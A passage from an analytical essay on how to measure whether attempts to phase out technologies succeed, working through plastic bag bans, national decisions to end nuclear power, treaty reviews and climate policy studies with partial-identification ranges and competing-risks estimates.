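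UNEP calculated the percentages only for measures that had come into force, so they leave out some failures. They exclude Tanzania's 2006 ban on bags and bottles, which the government never implemented, and a ban that Mali adopted in 2012 but had not brought into force. Footnotes mention earlier laws that went unenforced in at least ten other places, including Cameroon, Bhutan, France and New Delhi. If these ten laws count as separate failures and are not already among the 140 measures, the success rate among known outcomes falls from 60 to about 53 per cent, and the possible range becomes 28 to 75 per cent.

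### The case for reporting a range

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has spent decades arguing that researchers should report such ranges. His starting point is a simple identity:

overall success rate = (rate among known cases × share known) + (rate among unknown cases × share unknown)

For UNEP's figures, the first part is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. The second part is 0.5 times an unknown rate from 0 to 1, so the total lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Manski (2003) proves in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that the data alone cannot narrow this range further.

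The width of the range always equals the share of outcomes that are missing. In the tobacco count, only 2 of the 22 attempts were still open, so if the two Californian bans count as successes, the final success rate for those 22 attempts must lie between 9 and 18 per cent.

Only better data or additional assumptions can narrow such a range, whereas a confidence interval narrows as the sample grows. If UNEP had reviewed 1,400 regulations and had no data on half of them, the range would still be 30 to 80 per cent.

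Researchers usually assume that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that whether an outcome is known is unrelated to what it was. A researcher who reports 60 per cent is making this assumption, often without saying so. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, says the assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. He thinks researchers make it because journals, officials and the public reward definite answers, a temptation he calls "the lure of incredible certitude".

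His alternative follows from what he calls the law of decreasing credibility, which is that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. A range based on weak assumptions also gives people who disagree a common starting point. People who think bag bans usually work and people who think they are useless can both accept 30 to 80 per cent, provided they accept UNEP's classification of the known cases.

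UNEP's range is wide, but it still rules out the claims that these measures almost never produce large early drops and that they nearly always do. It doesn't show whether most of them do, because 50 per cent falls inside it. The statistician William Cochran, who had helped to suggest a similar approach in 1954, later dismissed its results as too large to be useful. Manski replies that if the range is wide, researchers should accept that they cannot draw the conclusion they wanted.

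### Assumptions that would narrow it

Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the range. The table does this for UNEP's figures.

| Assumption about the cases without data | Overall success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30–80% |
| They succeeded no more often than the known cases | 30–60% |
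| Between 20% and 60% of them succeeded | 40–60% |
| They succeeded exactly as often as the known cases | 60% |

The second row is reasonable if weakly monitored bans are usually weakly enforced too. If failures are easier to notice than successes, the cases with unknown outcomes did better than those with known outcomes, and the range is 60 to 80 per cent instead. The lower limit in the third row needs evidence, such as a study of unmonitored bans in similar countries.

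A researcher could also make an assumption about only some of the missing cases. Suppose that 20 of the 50 missing outcomes in a sample of 100 are missing only because the bans are new, and that new bans succeed 60 per cent of the time, like the known ones. Those 20 bans would add 12 expected successes to the 30 already known. The other 30 could all have failed or all have succeeded, so the expected success rate is between 42 and 72 per cent.

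Another approach is to find two groups of laws that probably succeed equally often but have different amounts of missing data. Suppose only 50 of the 100 laws require officials to report results.

| | Known successes | Known failures | Unknown | Possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting required | 24 | 16 | 10 | 48–68% |
| No reporting required | 6 | 4 | 40 | 12–92% |

If both groups have the same success rate, that rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 48 and 68 per cent. Unlike the assumption that outcomes are missing at random, the assumption of equal rates can sometimes be proved wrong, because the rates could not be equal if the two ranges did not overlap. Here they overlap, but the assumption is still doubtful because governments that require reports are probably better at enforcement too.

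### Bag laws and shoreline litter

Careful evaluations can replace some of these assumptions with evidence. *Plastic bag bans and fees reduce harmful bag litter on shorelines* (Papp and Oremus, 2025, *Science*) examined 182 American bag policies that began between 2017 and 2023. It used data from 45,067 cleanups in which volunteers picked up litter along coasts, rivers and lakes and recorded each item in one of 60 categories.

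For each area, Papp and Oremus calculated plastic bags as a share of all items collected. They then used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how this share changed after a policy began with how it changed over the same period in areas without one. Suppose bags rise from 4 to 7 per cent of litter in towns without a policy, and from 4 to 5.5 per cent in towns with one. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the policy increased the share of bags. But the share rose by 1.5 percentage points less than in the other towns, so the estimated effect of the policy is a reduction of 1.5 points.

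A comparison group also helps avoid overstating a ban's effect. *As Negotiators Struggle to Advance a Plastics Treaty* (Gross, 2026) reports that blocked oil shipments from the Middle East have disrupted the supply and price of plastics. If bags become scarce or expensive, people will probably use fewer of them with or without a ban, so a country whose ban began in 2026 could easily give it too much credit.

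Papp and Oremus found that bag policies reduced the share of bags in litter by 25 to 47 per cent relative to areas without policies, depending on which of five statistical methods they used. Since bags made up 4.5 per cent of items on average, this is a difference of about one to two percentage points. The effect grew over the first five years. Bottles, straws and food containers did not decline in the same way, so it is unlikely that bags declined because people were littering less in general.

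The effect came mostly from places where bags had made up a large share of the litter, averaging 13.2 per cent of items. The policies had no visible effect where bags had been uncommon. Bans that exempted thicker bags had the smallest and least certain effects. Fees seemed to work better than bans, but there were too few fees to be sure.

The share of bags in litter rose over the period even in areas with plastic bag policies, though less than elsewhere. In the University of Delaware's *Efficacy of plastic bag bans*, Oremus describes the policies' effect on the litter problem as "just making it grow more slowly".

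The main analysis leaves out areas that had repealed a bag policy, along with their neighbours. This is sensible for estimating what a policy does while it is in force, but it introduces survivorship bias if the result is taken as the average effect of passing one. Suppose towns pass 100 policies, repeal 20 with no lasting effect, and keep 80 that each reduce the share of bags by 36 per cent. The average reduction across all 100 is 29 per cent.

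### Carrier bags and bin bags

A ban can also remove one product and increase the use of another. Taylor (2019), in *Bag leakage*, studied this in California, where 139 cities and counties banned thin plastic carrier bags between 2007 and 2015, according to Chicago Booth. Because the bans began at different times, Taylor could use shops' sales records to compare places that had a ban with places that did not have one yet.

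The bans eliminated 40 million pounds (about 18,000 tonnes) of plastic carrier bags a year. But sales of small bin bags rose by 120 per cent, medium ones by 64 per cent and tall ones by 6 per cent, which added back 12 million pounds of plastic. Many shoppers had been lining their bins with free carrier bags, and Taylor estimates that they had reused 12 to 22 per cent of the bags this way. A later study, described in the University of Georgia's *Plastic bag bans may drive other bag sales*, also found that sales of four-gallon bin bags rose by 55 to 75 per cent and eight-gallon ones by 87 to 110 per cent.

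The leakage formula used for coal also applies here, except that the leakage is to another product rather than another country. Dividing 12 million by 40 million gives a leakage rate of 30 per cent.

Shops still largely stopped supplying plastic carrier bags, as the bans required. Observers counted bags at checkouts in seven San Francisco Bay Area shops, and a 2017 draft of Taylor's study reports an average of 3.73 plastic bags per transaction in shops without a policy and practically none in shops with one. Even after subtracting the extra bin bags, the plastic saved was 70 per cent of the weight of the carrier bags eliminated. This figure excludes any thicker reusable bags that shoppers bought instead.

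### World production and the treaty talks

These savings are tiny compared with the world's plastic output. UNEP put 2015 production at 400 million tonnes and expected it to grow rapidly over the following 10 to 15 years. A 1 per cent rise from that level would add 4 million tonnes, more than 300 times California's net saving. Hundreds of bans of that size could succeed while the world made more plastic every year, just as several countries gave up coal power while world demand for coal rose.

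A global treaty could affect that total, but governments have not agreed on one. They began work in 2022 and gave themselves two years, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Talks in Busan and Geneva ended without a deal, and a central dispute is whether to cap production (Jendrischik, 2026, *Plastikabkommen*). A new negotiating document appeared in August 2026, a year after the Geneva talks collapsed, and campaigners complained that it diluted key measures (SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'*, 2026).

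Julio Cordano, who chairs the plastics treaty talks, thinks a deal is possible when they resume in Nairobi in March 2027. As of 5 December 2026, countries were still divided over production limits, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*.

The treaty talks do not count as an attempt under the rule adopted for tobacco, so their collapse in Geneva is not counted as a failed phase-out. A treaty that only stopped production from growing would not count as an attempt either.

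### How to code the cases

Researchers need two codes for missing outcomes. A case is open if it has not yet had time to succeed or fail, and unknown if it has had time but nobody has published the result. Kenya banned plastic bags in 2017, so a review completed in February 2018 should code that ban as open. The foreword to UNEP's report credits the ban with helping to clear the country's national parks, but the report's table of national policies has no information on its impact. Haiti banned plastic bags and foam containers in 2013, and UNEP still had no information on the ban's impact five years later, so that case is unknown. Researchers should count both kinds of case in the total number of attempts.

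The table applies these codes using the information UNEP had in 2018, except for the Californian bans and the treaty.

| Attempt or proposal | What happened | Code |
|---|---|---|
| China, foam tableware, 1999 | No enforcement; government lifted the ban in 2013 | Failure |
| Tanzania, bags and bottles, 2006 | Government never implemented the ban | Failure |
| New York City, foam containers, 2015 | Ban ended soon after protests from the plastics industry | Failure |
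| New York City, second ban, 2017 | City restored the ban after rebutting the industry's claims | Open |
| Zimbabwe, foam containers, 2012 | No enforcement until 2017, then a temporary suspension | Open |
| Haiti, bags and foam containers, 2013 | No information | Unknown |
| Bangladesh, plastic bags, 2002 | Good early response, but use rose again after some years | Early success, later failure |
| Californian cities and counties, thin carrier bags | Shops stopped handing them out; sales of bin bags rose | Success, with 30% leakage |
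| Global plastics treaty | No agreement | Not an attempt |

New York has two entries, as Washington state did for its cigarette bans. Zimbabwe has one, because the government suspended its ban only so that businesses had more time to find other containers. China's ban is easy to overlook because UNEP mentions it only in a footnote to the country's later rules on plastic bags.

Some American states, including Michigan, have also passed laws that stop towns from regulating bags. Papp and Oremus counted 17 states with full prohibitions of this kind by September 2024. Such a law is not itself an attempt to reverse a technology, but any existing local ban it cancels counts as a failed one. Even when there is no ban to cancel, and so no case to code, the law affects the sample by preventing attempts in places where legislators were hostile to them.

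Bangladesh needs two codes because its outcome depends on when it was measured. The same is true of South Africa, which banned the thinnest bags and put a levy on thicker ones in 2003. Bag use fell and then rose again, which UNEP attributes to weak enforcement. Even in Ireland, where a levy cut bag use by more than 90 per cent within a year, use gradually rose again as shoppers got used to paying, and the government raised the charge. UNEP's category of dramatic drops within a year could include all three countries, so every outcome in a dataset should have a date.

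## What counts as lasting: national decisions to end nuclear power

Bangladesh's bag ban worked at first and failed some years later. National decisions to end nuclear power can take decades to settle, so the date a study ends matters even more. In March 2018, Belgium's ministers confirmed that the country would give up nuclear power in 2025, but in May 2025 Belgium repealed its phase-out law. The phase-out would look on schedule in a study that ended in 2018 but would be a failure in one that ended in 2026.

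On any given date, an attempt is in one of four states. It is pending while the authority still intends to finish it, completed once use has ended, repealed if the authority formally abandons it before use ends, and relapsed if the technology comes back after completion.

Nuclear power suits this kind of study because so few countries have tried to give it up that a report can list them all, and because nobody can close or reopen a reactor unnoticed. What happened in each country is known, which is not true of many bag bans.

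### Which countries count

Under the rule adopted for tobacco, an attempt begins with a binding decision to end the use of an existing product. For nuclear power, that means a formal decision that would leave the country with no working plants. Ten countries have made such a decision. The table also includes Austria, which people often add to lists of these countries.

| Country | Decision | Planned end | What happened | Status in December 2026 |
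|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1980 | 2010 | Parliament allowed replacement reactors in 2010 | Repealed; six reactors in use |
| Italy | 1987 | No date | Last plant closed in 1990 | Completed; parliament approved a law in September 2026 towards lifting the ban on new plants |
| Netherlands | 1994 | 2003 | Government decided in 2006 to keep the last plant open until 2033 | Repealed; new plants planned |
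| Germany | 2002 | About 2022 | Last three reactors closed in April 2023 | Completed |
| Belgium | 2003 | 2025 | Parliament repealed the law in 2025 | Repealed |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 2009 | Only plant closed in December 2009 | Completed |
| Taiwan | 2016 | 2025 | Last plant closed in May 2025 | Completed; restarts planned from 2028 |
| Switzerland | 2017 | No date | One plant closed in 2019 | Pending; vote on lifting the ban in February 2027 |
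| South Korea | 2017 | Gradual, no date | Government abandoned the policy in 2022 | Repealed |
| Spain | 2019 | 2035 | Government postponed the first closures in 2026 | Pending; election winner promises repeal |
| Austria | 1978 | – | Finished plant never opened | Not an attempt |

Austria built a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, but voters rejected it in a referendum before it started up, and parliament then banned nuclear power. Although Austrians gave up a plant they had paid for, this was restraint because no household had ever used its electricity.

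Switzerland is a borderline case because its law forbids new plants but lets existing ones run for as long as they are safe. The law counts as an attempt because, like a generational tobacco ban, it lets existing use run out. Lithuania agreed to close its plant as a condition of joining the European Union, but motive does not affect the coding. Taiwan's phase-out was a government policy rather than a legal ban, but it still counts because the state owns the power company and could carry the policy out.

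The table omits Armenia and Kazakhstan, which are harder to classify. Armenia closed its only plant in 1989, after an earthquake, and restarted it in 1995. Kazakhstan closed its only plant in 1999 and now plans to build at least three. In both cases, the main evidence that anyone had decided to give up nuclear power is the closure itself. If another country had decided to close its only plant and then quietly kept it open, historians would probably not list it. Including Armenia and Kazakhstan would raise the completed attempts from 4 of 10 to 6 of 12, but it would add cases that were noticed because the plants had closed.

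This section does not count Japan as having ended nuclear power, even though every reactor there was shut in late 2013. The prime minister had called in 2011 for an eventual end to nuclear power, but no binding decision followed, and operators began restarting reactors in 2015. The section does not count the United States either. AI Impacts offers American nuclear power as a precedent for a long pause in AI because no plant begun after 1978 was finished until 2023, but the older plants kept running and have supplied about 20 per cent of the country's electricity since the late 1980s.

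### Postponement and repeal

Governments often postpone closures, so researchers need to decide when a delay becomes a repeal. Here, a delay is not a repeal as long as the government still intends to close every plant.

Spain postponed part of its nuclear exit in August 2026, when the government allowed the two reactors at Almaraz, which were due to close in 2027 and 2028, to run until June 2030. According to World Nuclear News' *Government approves extended operation of Almaraz plant* (2026), the ministry's reason was uncertainty in energy markets during the wars in the Middle East and Ukraine, and it said the last Spanish reactor would still close in 2035.

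Then, on 29 November, the conservative People's Party won the most seats in a general election. It has promised to abandon the closures, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports, and its likely coalition partner, Vox, agrees. Europa Press' *La derogación del cierre nuclear, promesa y reto* (2026) presents the repeal as a task for the new government's first 100 days. Spain has not yet repealed the closures, so its case remains pending, though perhaps not for long.

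From the start, the Spanish timetable gave reactors longer to run than the plan it replaced. The plants' owners agreed it in 2019 with Enresa, the state company that manages radioactive waste, and the cabinet adopted it in December 2023. Under the previous waste plan, the reactors would have closed after 40 years, between 2021 and 2028, according to the environment ministry's announcement, MITECO's *El Gobierno aprueba el Séptimo Plan General de Residuos Radiactivos* (2023). A researcher who measured the policy's success by how many years of operation it cut might therefore find that it cut none.

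Switzerland is also close to repealing its phase-out. Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026) reports that parliament voted in June 2026 to allow new plants. Opponents then collected 131,793 signatures to force a referendum on 28 February 2027. *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026), a statement by the opponents' alliance Nein zu neuen AKW, quotes a senior manager at the power company BKW who considers new Swiss plants unrealistic under present conditions. If she is right, Switzerland could repeal its phase-out and still run out of nuclear power as the old plants wear out. The phase-out would then be coded as a failed attempt, even though the technology disappeared anyway.

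Three other countries postponed closures before their cases were settled. Germany let its plants run longer in 2010, reversed course after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and missed its final deadline by three and a half months during the energy crisis of 2022. The Netherlands moved its last closure from 2003 to 2013 and later abandoned it. Belgium decided in 2022 to keep two reactors until 2035 and repealed its phase-out law in 2025. Two of the three countries gave up their phase-outs after delaying them, but Germany completed its own, so researchers should not code a phase-out as a failure just because it was postponed.

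### The count in 2000, 2012 and 2026

The next table shows what a researcher would have found at three dates, using the same rules each time. An attempt counts as settled if the country had completed or repealed it by that date. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible final completion rates for the attempts known at that date, calculated in the same way as for bag bans with missing outcomes.

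| Date | Attempts | Completed | Repealed | Pending | Completed, of all attempts | Completed, of settled attempts | Possible final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 33% | 100% | 33–100% |
| End of 2012 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 33% | 50% | 33–67% |
| December 2026 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 50% | 40–60% |

In 2000, Italy's attempt to end nuclear power was the only one that had been settled, and it had succeeded, so the success rate among settled attempts was 100 per cent. Sweden and the Netherlands were still officially committed to ending nuclear power, but both later repealed their decisions. The final success rate for the three attempts was therefore 33 per cent, the lowest possible given Italy's success. Of the two attempts pending in 2012, Germany completed its phase-out and Belgium repealed its decision.

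The rate among all attempts barely moved, partly by luck. The calculation treats every pending attempt as a failure, which would have been correct for Sweden and the Netherlands in 2000 but wrong for Germany in 2012.

Many of the decisions also came in clusters, which the overall figures don't show. Italy acted after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and Fukushima influenced the German, Swiss and South Korean decisions. The recent retreats in Belgium, Italy, Taiwan, Switzerland and Spain came within about two years of one another, after energy prices surged. Governments also copy each other. In Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026), a reporter recalls asking a Spanish clean-energy lobbyist in 2024 what it would take for Spain to keep its plants. The lobbyist pointed to Germany and answered, "We are following them." Like the American cigarette bans, these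 ten decisions are therefore far from independent, and a count made in a different decade might have included a different cluster.

### Censored cases and competing outcomes

Spain and Switzerland are censored cases, meaning their final outcomes had not yet occurred when the data were collected. Leaving such cases out produced the perfect record of 2000, but counting them as failures would have wrongly included Germany.

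One remedy is to compare decisions after a fixed time, such as 20 years, and leave out any that are more recent. Six of the ten are old enough. Within 20 years, Italy and Lithuania had finished their phase-outs and the Netherlands had repealed its decision. Germany, Belgium and Sweden had done neither, but each did one or the other later, after 21, 22 and 30 years respectively.

This method is easy to check, but it throws away the four newest attempts, including two that are already settled. Statisticians have a way to use them, called the Aalen–Johansen estimator. It can be worked out by hand:

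1. Give each of the ten attempts an equal share of 10 percentage points.
2. Put the attempts in order of how long they lasted, from the decision to the outcome or to December 2026.
3. When a country completes its phase-out, move its points to the "completed" column. When a country repeals, move its points to the "repealed" column.
4. When a pending attempt reaches the end of its record, divide its points equally among the attempts that lasted longer.

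| Years after decision | Event | Completed | Repealed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Italy finishes | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 5 | South Korea repeals | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 6 | Lithuania finishes | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 7 | Spain's record ends | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 9 | Taiwan finishes | 32% | 10% | 58% |
| 9 | Switzerland's record ends | 32% | 10% | 58% |
| 12 | Netherlands repeals | 32% | 25% | 44% |
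| 21 | Germany finishes | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| 22 | Belgium repeals | 46% | 39% | 15% |
| 30 | Sweden repeals | 46% | 54% | 0% |

Taiwan adds nearly 12 points rather than 10 because it and five other countries each received a sixth of Spain's share. Nothing happens between years 12 and 21, so the row for year 12 also applies at year 20. By then, an estimated 32 per cent of attempts have succeeded, 25 per cent have ended in repeal and 44 per cent are undecided (rounded figures).

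Completion and repeal are competing outcomes, because each prevents the other. A patient who dies of a heart attack cannot later die of cancer, so a medical study that counted such patients as lost to follow-up would overestimate deaths from cancer. A researcher interested only in completions might make the same mistake by counting South Korea as unfinished in 2022 and dividing its 10 points among the eight attempts that lasted longer. Some of those points would then go to Lithuania, Taiwan and eventually Germany and be counted as completions, as though South Korea's abandoned policy could still close its reactors.

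Treating both South Korea and the Netherlands in this way raises the estimate for completion within 20 years only from 32 to 34 per cent. The gap widens when Germany finishes in year 21. From then on, the mistaken method gives 56 per cent and the correct one 46. The error grows as repeals accumulate, so it is largest for slow phase-outs that have to survive many elections.

Even the correct method's present estimate for repeals is probably too low. The method divides Spain's points among the longer attempts, which assumes that Spain's prospects are the same as theirs were after seven years. That is hard to believe, because a party that has promised repeal won an election a week ago. If Spain and Switzerland both repeal in 2027, the figures for the first 20 years will be 30 per cent completed, 40 per cent repealed and 30 per cent undecided.

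The estimate depends as much on the starting date as on the method. Harrison dates Germany's phase-out from 2011 to 2023, which makes it a 12-year success. But Germany passed its first phase-out law in 2002, and the 2010 extension delayed the closures without cancelling them. Counting from 2011 instead of 2002 would raise the estimated share completed within 20 years from 32 to 46 per cent. It would also be a subtle form of selection, because people pick 2011 as the decisive moment knowing that the closures followed. In Spain's case, counting from the cabinet's 2023 decision instead of the 2019 agreement would change each 20-year figure by less than one percentage point.

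### After the last plant closes

A completed phase-out needs a second measure of duration, counted from the day use ends. By December 2026, Italy had gone 36 years without producing nuclear power, Lithuania almost 17, Germany more than three and a half, and Taiwan about one and a half. No nuclear plant in any of the four is producing electricity, so none of them has relapsed.

Two of them, Italy and Taiwan, have since taken steps to return to nuclear power. Italy's government first tried in 2008, when it proposed as many as ten new reactors, but voters stopped the plan in a 2011 referendum. Parliament approved a law for a second attempt in September 2026. In Taiwan, a majority voted on 28 November 2026 to scrap the "nuclear-free homeland" policy. The last plant to close could restart in two years, according to nuclear-news' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026). If a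 lasting phase-out is one that a country has completed and taken no steps to reverse, only Germany and Lithuania qualify, or 2 of the 10.

How easily a technology can return depends partly on what remains of it. Taiwan's power company hopes to reopen two of its three plants, in 2028 and 2029, but the third has been closed too long to reopen. Belgium's government has stopped all the country's reactors from being dismantled, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Atomkraft*, and wants to take them over from their operator, Engie. The government and Engie disagree about the price and have given themselves until 12 December to settle the outline of a deal (nuclear-news' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026)).

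Once its old reactors are gone, a country that changes its mind has to build new ones. Swiss estimates of the cost of a new plant range from 10 to 40 billion francs, and the referendum's organisers expect that one would take at least 20 years to supply electricity. Such obstacles seem to affect public opinion too. In a German poll in March 2025, 55 per cent wanted to restart the closed plants, but only 32 per cent supported building new reactors. Dismantling each German plant therefore makes the phase-out harder to undo, whatever the law allows.

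Researchers also have to decide how long after a closure to check for a restart. Armenia restarted its plant after more than six years, so a five-year check would have missed the only full return to nuclear power among the countries discussed here. So far, a ten-year check is possible only for Italy and Lithuania, and both pass it. Ten years is still short for some purposes, and no national exit from nuclear power has yet lasted 50. AI Impacts notes that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, which is of limited use to someone who wants a restriction to last 1,000.

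### Whether the exits were wise

People disagree strongly about whether these countries should have tried to end nuclear power. Heatmap News says Germany's decision to rely on Russian gas, alongside wind and solar power, instead of nuclear plants was a bet that turned out disastrously. In 2008, Italy's government called the country's exit a "terrible mistake" that had cost more than €50 billion. Researchers estimated in 2019 that the German closures were causing about 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution, because fossil fuels had replaced some of the lost electricity. Nein zu neuen AKW, by contrast, considers new nuclear plants dangerous, expensive and unnecessary, and wants Swiss voters to keep the ban. Harrison counts the German exit among the achievements of protest.

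None of this affects the coding, which records only whether a country did what it had decided to do. A harmful phase-out shows just as well as a beneficial one that a society can remove a technology it depends on.

The reason for a repeal matters, because a government may abandon a phase-out that it can't carry out or no longer wants. South Korea's repeal looks like a change of mind, since voters narrowly elected a president who had promised to keep the reactors, and no reactor had proved impossible to close. Belgium's case is less clear. Nuclear plants made about half of its electricity when the government decided in 2022 to keep two reactors, citing energy independence. The government could probably have closed them but was unwilling to accept the consequences. A dataset that records only "repealed" treats the two countries alike, although Belgium is better evidence of how dependence on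 a technology makes it difficult to remove.

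## What larger samples show

The ten nuclear decisions, like the 22 tobacco bans, are too few and too closely connected to give a general success rate for phase-outs. Researchers have also studied much larger samples of treaties, policies and changes in energy use, including one with 3,917 entries. They compiled these samples from databases, official reports or systematic searches, so famous successes were no more likely to be included than other cases. But a large sample can give a success rate for phase-outs only if its entries are attempted phase-outs and somebody has checked how each one ended.

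### Treaties that researchers have evaluated

Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Canada, led a ten-year review of research on whether treaties work, published in 2022. His team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, he explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine their results, his co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. This smaller group covered 53 treaties. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, 20 concerned trade and finance, 5 the environment, and 28 human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security.

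The studies measured different things, from trade flows to child labour, so the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If a treaty cut pollution by an estimated 10 per cent, the z-statistic is 2.5 with a standard error of 4 percentage points and 1.25 with a standard error of 8. The team then averaged the z-statistics for each policy area and checked whether the average was clearly above zero.

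This tests whether a treaty made a noticeable difference, not whether it reached its aim. A treaty meant to end a practice could pass by reducing it by a tenth. If countries outside a treaty changed as much as its members did, the treaty could fail even though its members had done everything they promised.

Only the trade and finance treaties had significant effects in the intended direction. The environmental treaties did not, but Poirier and Hoffman say in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that many treaties in the weaker areas "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied". With only five environmental treaties in the sample, it is hard to tell which is true of them.

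Whether the 1988 Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides, one of the five, looks successful can depend on the method. Down To Earth names it, along with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, as less successful than the trade treaties. But research by Isaksen, summarised by LSE, estimated how emissions would have changed if countries had not ratified Sofia and two similar agreements, and found that the three had led to sizeable reductions. Sofia and Kyoto limited pollution but were not phase-outs, since they didn't require members to give up a product or halve its use. Even firm evidence that they failed would therefore reveal little about bans.

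Hoffman's team also compared four ways of holding countries to a treaty: transparency, oversight, complaints and enforcement. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it. Among the other treaties, enforcement was the only one of the four associated with better results. Hoffman concludes that countries negotiating the plastics treaty should press for enforcement.

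The team planned this comparison in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so they did not find the pattern by trying comparisons until one worked. But the evidence is thin, because only 2 of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement, and both were environmental. Studies of those two treaties, however many there are, cannot show whether the difference came from enforcement or from something else the treaties had in common, such as a kind of pollution that was easy to control.

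The measured effects also depended on the starting date. Studies that measured change from when a treaty was signed found the largest effects. Those that started from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that started from when it came into force found none. Hoffman's team think the attention and pressure around negotiations may matter more than the resulting law.

The analysis covers only 53 of the world's more than 250,000 treaties. They are not a random sample, because each had to have been studied statistically and reported in enough detail. The team averaged results within each policy area and did not count how many treaties worked, so the findings don't show that 20 treaties succeeded and 33 failed. An average near zero can include both treaties that helped and treaties that did harm. Child labour, for example, appeared to rise in countries that joined the UN Convention on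 the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, because they face few consequences for ignoring them.

### Climate policies and sudden falls in emissions

Hoffman's team could include only treaties that other researchers had chosen to evaluate. Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, avoided this limit by starting from an OECD database of about 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries between 1998 and 2022, including many that nobody had evaluated. Schwarz, a co-author, notes in a set of slides of the same title that most research concerns a few headline policies.

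The researchers estimated how emissions in each sector, such as electricity or transport, should have changed given the country's economy and population. They then used a statistical procedure to test every possible date for a sudden drop below that path. They looked at policies only after finding the drops, checking which ones the government had introduced or tightened shortly before each drop. They found 63 successful interventions, which cut emissions by an average of 19 per cent and by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in total.

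Dividing 63 by 1,500 does not give a success rate, because the 1,500 are individual policies, whereas one of the 63 interventions may combine several. Heins does roughly this calculation in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, a post about the study, and puts "Success rate is 4.1%" in the headline.

In British electricity, for example, INET Oxford, an economics institute where researchers developed the method for finding sudden drops, describes two adjacent drops in emissions, in 2015 and 2016. They followed the introduction in 2013 of a minimum carbon price for power producers. In the same period, Britain also had renewable energy quotas, subsidies and auctions, stricter air pollution standards, and an announced coal phase-out. Without these policies, emissions would have been about 43.6 per cent higher, so together they cut emissions by about 30 per cent. This combined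 figure doesn't show how many of the policies succeeded separately. If each of the 63 interventions contained three policies, with no overlap, 189 of the 1,500 policies, or about 13 per cent, would belong to a successful combination.

Even that would not be a success rate, because the remaining policies did not necessarily fail. The method finds abrupt changes but often misses slow ones. Suppose a sector's emissions normally rise or fall by 5 per cent from one year to the next. A policy that cuts them by 14 per cent in a single year will stand out. A policy that cuts them by 1 per cent a year for 15 years produces the same total cut, but no single year looks unusual.

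A policy can also achieve its aim without much effect on a whole sector. A ban on incandescent bulbs could clear them from every shop yet barely change emissions from electricity. A policy that began in 2021 would have had little time to show any effect by 2022. If several countries adopt similar policies in the same year, emissions also fall in the countries used for comparison, so the difference understates the true effect.

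How much this matters depends on the share of successes that the method can detect. Suppose 300 of 1,500 policies reached their aims and the researchers could detect one in five. They would find 60, the same number as if only 75 policies had reached their aims and they could detect four in five. The true success rate would be 20 per cent in the first case and 5 per cent in the second. INET Oxford's announcement says that the study reveals "which have been effective and which have failed", but the study can identify only the effective ones.

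Its comparisons between kinds of policy are more useful here. Bans, building codes and subsidies were associated with larger reductions when governments combined them with taxes or carbon prices than when they used them alone. That suggests a ban works better if the product also becomes more expensive. The method may exaggerate the advantage of prices, though, because it tends to miss slow changes. A tax can change what power companies burn within months, whereas a building code takes effect only as people put up new buildings.

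### The slow effects of many policies

Two years later, in *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* (2026), Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues measured the gradual changes. They used 3,917 policies from an International Energy Agency database. The policies cover 43 countries from 2000 to 2022: the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and Brazil, Russia, India, Indonesia, China and South Africa.

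For each country and year, the researchers counted the policies adopted since 2000, rather than judging each one, and compared the total with carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output. Their statistical model compares each country with itself over time and removes any change that affected all countries in the same year. It also adjusts for differences such as income and the size of the service sector. On average, one additional policy was associated with about 0.055 per cent lower emissions per unit of output, and 100 additional policies with about 5.4 per cent lower emissions.

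Across all the countries, this implies that climate policies prevented a total of 27.5 billion tonnes of emissions between 2000 and 2022, including 3.1 billion in 2022. The total is 15 to 46 times the estimate by Stechemesser and colleagues for similar countries and years. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues attribute the gap to the earlier study's focus on abrupt drops in emissions.

Missed effects are probably only part of the explanation. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier method gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. Governments that can cut emissions cheaply may also pass more climate policies, just as governments with old coal plants were quicker to join the coal alliance. The United States added policies steadily while cheap gas was replacing coal for commercial reasons. The model's estimate of the policies' effect may include some of that decline.

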